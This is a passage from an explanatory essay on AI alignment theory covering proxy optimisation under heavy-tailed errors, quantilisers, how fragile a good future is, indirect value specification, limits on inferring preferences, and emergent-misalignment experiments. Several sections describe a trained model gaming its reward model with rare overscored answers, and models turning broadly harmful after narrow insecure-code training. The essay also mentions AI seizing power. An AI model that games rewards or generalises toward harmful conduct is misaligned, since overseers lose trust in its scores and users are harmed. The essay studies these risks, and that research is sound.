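where V is true value and X is an independent error. What happens when an agent selects for very high scores depends mainly on how often X is extremely large. An error is heavy-tailed if the chance of exceeding a given size shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as that size grows. People's wealth roughly follows such a pattern, whereas their height does not. Kwa and colleagues prove that if the errors have sufficiently light tails, selecting for ever higher scores brings ever higher true value. If they are heavy-tailed, and extreme errors are common enough compared with extreme values, expected true value falls back to the average of an unselected outcome.

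A simplified example shows why. Suppose each outcome's score is its true value plus an error. True value follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the error is zero except in one outcome in a million, where it adds 1,000 points. Among outcomes that score at least 3, nearly all have high true value, and the average true value is 3.3. Among those that score at least 5, most are errors, and the average falls to about 1.2. Above 10, almost all are errors, and the average is close to zero.

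Kwa and colleagues studied whether a common safeguard in training language models prevents this. Developers train a model to get high scores from a reward model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer, but they penalise it for departing too far from its original behaviour. If the reward model's errors are heavy-tailed, the trained model can get arbitrarily high average scores with almost no penalty and no gain in true value. It does so by behaving normally nearly all the time and very occasionally giving an answer that the reward model scores far too highly.

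Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two fairly small reward models, using tens of thousands of sampled texts and a search for texts with unusually high scores. The scores mostly looked light-tailed, and the search found nothing extreme enough to exploit in this way. That is reassuring about those two models, but scores for chatbot answers are weak evidence about scores for whole futures. Their favorable result for light tails also requires errors to be independent of true value, which they note is probably not the case in practice.

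### Limiting how hard an agent optimises

If extreme optimisation is the problem, an agent could be designed to optimise less. Cross and colleagues mention one such design, Jessica Taylor's quantiliser, which ranks the available actions by the proxy and then picks at random from the top share q instead of taking the highest-ranked one. In the example with rare errors of 1,000 points, an agent that picked from the top 0.135% would get an average true value of about 3.3, while one that always took the highest-scoring action would get about zero.

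This works because a quantiliser can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as a random choice would. If one action in a million is disastrous, an agent that picks at random from the top 1% has at most a 1 in 10,000 chance of disaster per choice. But if the proxy ranks all the disastrous actions in that top 1%, the agent has about a 63% chance of at least one disaster over 10,000 independent choices.

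A quantiliser also depends on bad actions being rare to begin with. At the railway junction, an agent that picks from the top half of the four settings chooses between the best setting and the crash. Its average is 0.45, which is worse than the 0.50 it would get by setting the switches at random. The results of Kwa and colleagues on selecting for high scores also apply, since a quantiliser with a very small q accepts only very high scores. Someone must therefore choose q and find a source of mostly harmless actions without knowing exactly where the proxy is wrong.

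### How much of the best future most futures would miss

The models so far concern an agent that optimises for the wrong thing. In *No Easy Eutopia*, Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025) argue that the future could lose most of its potential value even without such an agent. They imagine a "common-sense utopia" of a hundred billion happy, free people at peace with one another, and ask whether it would be "mostly great", which they define as achieving at least half the value of the best future that people could realistically reach.

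"No Easy Eutopia" measures the value of futures by gambles, with extinction at 0 and the best realistic future at 1. A future is worth less than 0.5 if a 50–50 gamble between the best future and extinction would be better than having that future for certain. The paper calls a theory of value "fussy" if mostly-great futures are very unlikely on that theory, say below 1%, assuming humanity survives but nobody tries harder than people do today to bring about the best outcome.

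Moorhouse and MacAskill argue, in part, that a single moral mistake could be enough to lose most of the future's value. People might settle on the wrong account of well-being, mistreat digital minds, or create far too few or too many people. To illustrate this, they model a future's value as the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. With five factors, the average future is worth about 0.03, one at the 75th percentile is worth 0.034, and one at the 99.9th percentile is worth 0.48.

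In this model, only about 1.5% of futures are worth at least half as much as that last one. If value were the average of the same five factors instead of their product, about 69% would pass the equivalent test, so most of the pessimism comes from multiplying the factors. The result also depends on the factors being independent, but a society that reflects carefully about animals may also reflect carefully about digital minds. If all five factors always rose and fell together, about 13% of futures would pass the test even with the factors multiplied.

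Their other argument concerns how value grows with resources, and it doesn't need the product.

| How value grows | How hard it is to reach a mostly-great future |
|---|---|
| In proportion to resources, without limit | Very hard. Humanity must use most of the roughly 20 billion galaxies it could affect, and use them very well |
| Up to a limit on the value of the whole universe | Very hard. Humanity's part is so small that value still grows almost in proportion |
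| Up to a limit on what humanity adds, with separate limits for good and bad things | Very hard. Even a tiny share of bad things prevents it |
| Up to a limit on what humanity adds, after subtracting bad from good | Fairly easy |

On a theory where value grows in proportion to resources, using a lot of resources isn't enough to achieve most of the possible value. Moorhouse and MacAskill think the best uses of matter and energy probably produce far more value than nearly all others. They note that the best experiences seem far better than ordinary ones, and cite a survey in which over half of respondents rated their most intense experience at least twice as intense as their second most intense. If that pattern holds for everything valuable, a civilisation could fill the galaxies with happy people and still miss most of the possible value.

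The third row is less obvious. Suppose that a common-sense utopia around one star already achieves half the maximum value that good things can contribute, and that bad things count equally in the other direction. A civilisation across all the galaxies could then reach the full maximum from good things, but one star system's worth of misery would cancel half of that value.

The argument covers only theories that rank every pair of prospects and satisfy the other standard axioms of rational choice, so it leaves out views on which some futures, like some careers, cannot be ranked against each other. A more basic objection is that theories with no upper limit on value imply that reckless gambles are worth taking. If value grows in proportion to resources, a 0.001% chance of a near-best future, with extinction otherwise, is better than a guaranteed common-sense utopia. Moorhouse and MacAskill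 agree that this is a reason to consider limits.

They reply that only the theory in the last row makes a mostly-great future easy to reach, and that this theory has implausible consequences. For example, it can treat a future with a million galaxies of flourishing and a million galaxies of equal misery as no better than extinction, but as mostly great if it contains one more happy solar system. This is a strong objection to the theory. It is a weak objection that the theory is only one of several possible ones, because it could still fit a person's considered judgements better than the others do.

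Someone who is unsure which moral theory is right also has to decide how to compare the theories' scales. In one of Moorhouse and MacAskill's illustrations, the common-sense utopia is worth 0.0001 on an unlimited theory and 0.8 on each of two limited ones. With equal weights, it is worth 0.53 overall, which counts as mostly great. If the unlimited theory gets a thousand times the weight of each of the others because more is at stake on that theory, the utopia is worth about 0.002.

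Even if Moorhouse and MacAskill are right, a future that misses most of the achievable value could still be wonderful. A common-sense utopia worth 0.0001 on their scale would have a hundred billion happy people, whereas Yudkowsky's fragile futures contain almost nothing worth having. People might also reach a narrow target. Moorhouse and MacAskill calculate the odds on the assumption that nobody makes a serious effort to find the best future. They leave open whether people might come to agree on what is valuable, or trade with one another so that each gets most of what they care about.

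## Whether a simple procedure can replace a complex theory

Someone who thinks a full theory of value would be very long may still hope to avoid writing it. A man who wants his door painted the colour of a particular brick can hand the painter the brick instead of describing the colour. Indirect specification similarly points to a process that would find out what is valuable, such as careful reflection by well-informed people. Soares's *The Value Learning Problem* discusses how to build an AI system that learns what to value in this way, since a formal statement of people's intentions might fit them poorly.

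Conditional description length explains how the statement can become so short. If V is a theory of value and H is a full description of human minds, then

K(V) ≤ K(H) + K(V | H) + c,

where c is a small constant. Suppose H takes a trillion bits, and a procedure for getting from human minds to their values takes 10,000. Written from nothing, the theory might take anything up to about a trillion bits. Somebody who already has the minds to consult needs only the 10,000. In the same way, 20 bits are enough to pick out any one of a million books in a library, though a single book may contain 8 million.

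A simple procedure for finding people's values could exist even if the complexity of value thesis is true, because the thesis is only about stating those values directly. But according to Arbital, nobody yet knows a simple rule that would take in observations of people and return their true values.

### Three ways to point

Philosophers proposed such pointers long before anyone wanted to give one to a machine. Under Roderick Firth's 1952 ideal observer theory, an act is right if an imaginary ideal observer would approve of it. This observer knows and can vividly imagine every non-moral fact, has no stake in the matter and no passion for anyone in particular, is consistent, and is otherwise a normal human being. The last condition brings in most of human psychology, which the theory may need because an observer who had all the facts but no human feelings might approve of nothing.

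Reflective equilibrium can also be used to define value. Under this definition, something is valuable for a person if she would judge it valuable after reaching reflective equilibrium. This doesn't require inventing an observer, but two people may end up with different values.

The most ambitious proposal is Yudkowsky's (2004) *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, which he offered as the goal for a very powerful AI. He begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, when it is actually in box B. Fred chooses box A, but in an obvious sense he wants box B, and Yudkowsky calls this second kind of want his volition. The AI would work out the volition of everyone alive, meaning what we would want "if we knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and had grown up further together. It would act where these wishes agree.

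The extrapolation would include all of people's separate drives without anyone having to list them, because it is worked out from the minds that have those drives. One question for the extrapolation would be how people would want a volition to be worked out, and the answer could correct or replace the original procedure.

### What the pointer must still specify

A process doesn't extrapolate a person's wishes just because its programmer calls it an extrapolation. Yudkowsky remarks that a programmer could give that name to a process that replaces the person with a potted plant and interprets the waving of its leaves. An exact procedure must specify answers to at least three questions that the phrase "what we would want" leaves open.

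An extrapolation procedure has to specify whose minds count. Yudkowsky would start with the people alive when the procedure runs and let them decide whether to include chimpanzees, which gives the chimpanzees no say. He rejects starting with a separate extrapolation for each individual, partly because a six-month-old has no wish to become an adult. An AI that followed only the child's own wishes might turn her into something other than an adult.

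The procedure must also specify which changes to a mind count as improvements. In another of Yudkowsky's examples, Fred decides to kill Steve because he hates him, but says he is doing it to protect others. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who hates nobody. Yudkowsky concludes that the killing is not part of Fred's volition. A different procedure could keep Fred's hatred and discard his moral objection to acting on it, with an equally consistent result. How far the procedure extrapolates also matters. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons we could not understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is probably a good reason to stop people destroying cheesecakes, but perhaps not to fill anyone's life with them.

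When people disagree, Yudkowsky suggested that a strong, settled wish of 10% of humanity might outweigh a weak, confused preference of 60%, so he did not want a simple majority vote. He also wanted more agreement for steering the future toward a particular outcome than for ruling one out. Two days after writing these rules he demoted them, because a starting procedure that requires compromise makes it very hard to abandon compromise later. Anyone who keeps the rules needs a scale for comparing the strength of different people's wishes.

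Each choice in the procedure might take only a few lines, so the procedure could stay short, but changing a line could lead to a different future. Yudkowsky accepts that several reasonable starting points might each lead to a different final procedure that is acceptable by its own standards, and says he could accept any of them if the resulting future was a nice place to live. He also considers a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would look at the predicted outcome and return a single bit, yes or no.

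### What people's choices cannot reveal

Fred's case required a judgement about which part of him was the goal and which was the mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone can't settle such questions. They suppose that an observer already knows everything a person would do in every situation. This complete record is her policy, π. The observer tries to split it into a reward function R, which scores each action in each situation from −1 to 1, and a planner p, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her skill and all her biases. A pair fits her behaviour if

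p(R) = π.

Take a woman who faces one choice in her life, between cake and fruit, and takes the cake. At least four accounts fit.

| Account | Score for cake | Score for fruit | How she decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| She likes cake and chooses well | 1 | 0 | Takes the higher score |
| She dislikes cake and chooses badly | −1 | 0 | Takes the lower score |
| She cares about neither | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the scores are |
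| She thinks fruit better for her but has a sweet tooth | 0.3 | 0.6 | Adds 0.5 to anything sweet, then takes the higher total |

A friend who believed the first account would buy her more cake. One who believed the second would hide it, one who believed the third wouldn't bother, and one who believed the fourth would put out a bowl of fruit.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem is that every reward function is compatible with every policy, where a policy is a full description of how a person would act in any situation. The proof takes one line, since there is always a planner, or rule for turning rewards into behavior, that produces the policy whatever the rewards are. Watching the person for longer doesn't help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy. Using an earlier theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues, they add that whatever a helper does, there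 is some reward function under which it falls short of the best result by at least half of the largest possible shortfall.

Scientists face a similar difficulty whenever many theories fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest theory fails here. The first three accounts in the table are what they call degenerate pairs, and each has a version for any policy, however long. In the first, the woman wants to do exactly what she does and always succeeds. Applying the planner to the rewards in any fitting pair gives the policy, so no fitting pair can be much shorter than the policy. A few lines of code turn the policy into any of the degenerate pairs, so these are at most slightly longer than the policy. If her policy takes a million bits and each of these steps takes 200, every fitting pair needs at least 999,800 bits and the degenerate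 ones need at most 1,000,200, which puts them within 400 bits of the simplest fitting pair.

The same method shows that simplicity can't distinguish a goal from its opposite. Let −p be the planner that reverses the sign of every reward and then does what p would do. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π,

so the reversed pair fits exactly as well as the original, and describing it takes only the few extra bits needed for two minus signs. The sweet-toothed woman becomes someone with scores of −0.3 and −0.6 who gets her own goals backwards. (These results assume a programming language in which such steps are short. As with Müller's rigged computer, someone could design a language in which the true pair is simply "0".)

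Beyond what they prove, Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the reasonable pair, the one that fits human judgements about when people are being irrational, is considerably more complex than the degenerate ones. Their arguments are informal. A reasonable pair has to account for the strength of each bias in each situation, for example why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Judgements of rationality also vary between cultures, between individuals and even with the order of the questions, so choosing one set of judgements adds information that the policy doesn't contain. Philosophers and economists have looked for a simple rule for a very long time without agreeing on one. Armstrong and Mindermann describe the candidates so far, including reflective equilibrium, as "underdefined and disputed".

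The conjecture matters more than the theorems for the length of a pointer. The theorems show that "prefer the simplest explanation" is not enough, but adding a short assumption might be. A single bit distinguishes a pair from its reversal, though observation can't provide that bit. People agree quite often about one another's mistakes, and Armstrong and Mindermann infer that they share what the paper calls normative assumptions, which are beliefs about which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. The pointer is short if those assumptions are few, but they may take a lot of space to write down if the conjecture is right.

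Yudkowsky's procedure could use evidence from Fred's brain as well as his behaviour. A scan might show that the woman regrets the cake every evening. But the observer would still need a reason to treat the regret as insight and the appetite as error.

### Whether language models already know

Large language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, which is full of judgements about mistakes, regrets and good behaviour. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Barnett (2023) argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released that year, had made much of the older pessimism out of date. He was addressing Yudkowsky, Soares and Rob Bensinger, who all worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI).

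Barnett separates the task of obtaining an explicit function that evaluates outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from the task of making an AI care about the function's output. He claims that GPT-4 was well on the way to completing the first task, because "the system is able to transparently pinpoint to us which outcomes are good". He says he is not claiming that GPT-4 cares about human values, or that anyone at MIRI expected a superintelligence to be unable to understand them.

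Yudkowsky replied that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting what people approve of. He argued that the complexity of value matters because a complicated thing is harder to get into an AI's preferences than a single bit, however well the AI can already predict people. Soares had made the same point, recalling that people had always expected an AI to work out what humans value, but that "the hard bit is in making it care".

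The older texts that Barnett collected partly support both sides. In 2016 Soares wrote that extracting preferences safely from a model of a human "would be no easy task", which concerns Barnett's first task. In 2010 Yudkowsky praised the remark that "controlling Earth's destiny is only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", and Bensinger admits that neither Soares nor Yudkowsky expected such good language ability so early. But MIRI wrote in its 2017 research agenda that working out the intended goals was not enough, and that "the system must also somehow be deliberately constructed to pursue them". GPT-4 was evidence only about the difficulty of working out the goals.

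An Arbital entry from the same period clarifies the standard for the first task, which requires a function that takes "a complete but purely physical description of the universe" and returns its value. According to the entry, the shortest rule for learning value from evidence is plausibly much shorter than value written out directly, but every formal proposal for such a rule had failed immediately. GPT-4 had the much easier task of judging short descriptions in English, and Barnett was asking only for the reliability of an average person.

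Neither side argued that a theory of value is short. A program can judge an outcome in a few lines of code by sending a description of it to a language model, or to a person with good judgment, and printing the verdict. The information about what is valuable is then in the model or the person rather than in the program. Barnett himself concludes that the complexity of value "just means that extremely naive approaches to alignment won't work", such as writing the goal by hand.

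A better model also makes the wrong goals easier to specify. If a model has a million concepts, 20 bits can pick out any of them, including both "kind" and "looks kind to whoever is checking". Someone who wants an AI to adopt the first therefore needs both a short description of it and some reason to expect that training will select it over rivals with equally short descriptions.

### Narrow training with broad effects

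Training experiments give some evidence about how compactly a model represents good conduct. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts a 2025 experiment in which Jan Betley and colleagues trained models to write computer code with security holes. The models then gave toxic and harmful answers to questions unrelated to code. If they had stored a separate rule for every kind of case, teaching them to behave badly in one kind should not have affected the others. Training on secure code had no such effect, and neither did training on insecure code presented as teaching material. The second comparison is more interesting because the code was just as faulty and only its apparent purpose differed.

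The effect, called emergent misalignment, has appeared in many other models. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) repeated the insecure-code training on four model families, took 240 answers from each version, and found worse behavior in all four. According to *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026), training on bad medical advice also produces it, and researchers have found that internal features associated with kinds of character help cause it.

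A very small change to a model can be enough to alter whether it behaves well or badly. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports this effect with a single rank-1 adapter, which changes a whole table of weights by multiplying two lists of numbers together. For a table with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, the lists contain 10,000 numbers, compared with 25 million in the table. At 16 bits each, those 10,000 numbers take 160,000 bits, or ten pages of code, whereas a model with seven billion weights takes 112 billion bits. The difference between good and bad conduct can therefore be described fairly briefly given the model, but that description depends on the much more complex model it modifies.

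Narrow training that improves conduct would be better evidence, because breaking something is usually easier than making it work. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) started with a seven-billion-weight model that they had trained only to be helpful. They wrote four constitutions, one consequentialist, one Kantian, one based on virtue, and one for an AI that serves human authority. Another model used each constitution to rewrite answers to harmful requests. They then trained each new version of the original model on 500 ordinary helpful answers and 500 rewritten ones. In the narrow versions, the rewritten answers were all about harassment or all about illegal acts.

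The narrow versions behaved better on a broad safety test, including on kinds of harm the researchers had removed from the training examples. Part of the gain may come from a general tendency to refuse suspicious requests, which needs little moral knowledge. But the narrow versions also adopted the views in their constitutions. For example, the one trained on consequentialist answers agreed more with consequentialist statements than with Kantian ones.

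This suggests that a few hundred examples can select one of several outlooks that the model had largely learned already. The four differed in how well they carried over to new subjects, and their ranking changed between broad and narrow training. The short description "good conduct, as the model understands it" may therefore fit several moral theories, which brings back the problem of whose values to point to.

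Researchers still dispute why the effects spread so far. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried various training schedules and found no strong run in which a model learned the narrow task equally well and behaved better elsewhere. That fits the idea that behaving badly in general is simpler for the model than behaving badly on one task. But what counts as simple seems to depend on what the model has already seen. In a controlled experiment in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026), bad behaviour on a hard task spread further when the original training had included more of that behaviour. The ratio of this spread to the effect on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37. On an easy task, the original training made little difference.

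The effect may also be less reliable than it looks. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, largely because of the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were made equal, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. Scores also depend on which program assigns them, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* cites work in which the usual measure failed to distinguish bad values from a general loss of ability.

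### Extreme cases

All these tests use requests that a person might type, such as a question about the best time of day to rob a shop. They don't show how a model would rank outcomes that only a very powerful agent could bring about, which is where slightly different theories disagree most. Training data may not determine which ranking is right. Arbital warns that examples might determine 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte theory and leave the other 50 ambiguous. If nearly every happy person in the data has real friends, the examples can't show whether happiness without friends would be enough.

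Whether this matters depends on how people use the model. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* points out that image classifiers make mistakes no human would make on pictures designed to fool them, yet may still be reliable enough for real use. AI systems with somewhat alien motives might also be adequate. But the essay calls it extremely dangerous to rely on such motives to keep a smarter-than-human AI from taking power over people.

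People have no settled view of some extreme cases, such as the endless repetition of one perfect hour. A model that has learned everything people have written about such a case can report their disagreement. To go further, it would have to work out what they would think after reflection, and someone would first have to choose whose reflection to follow and how far.
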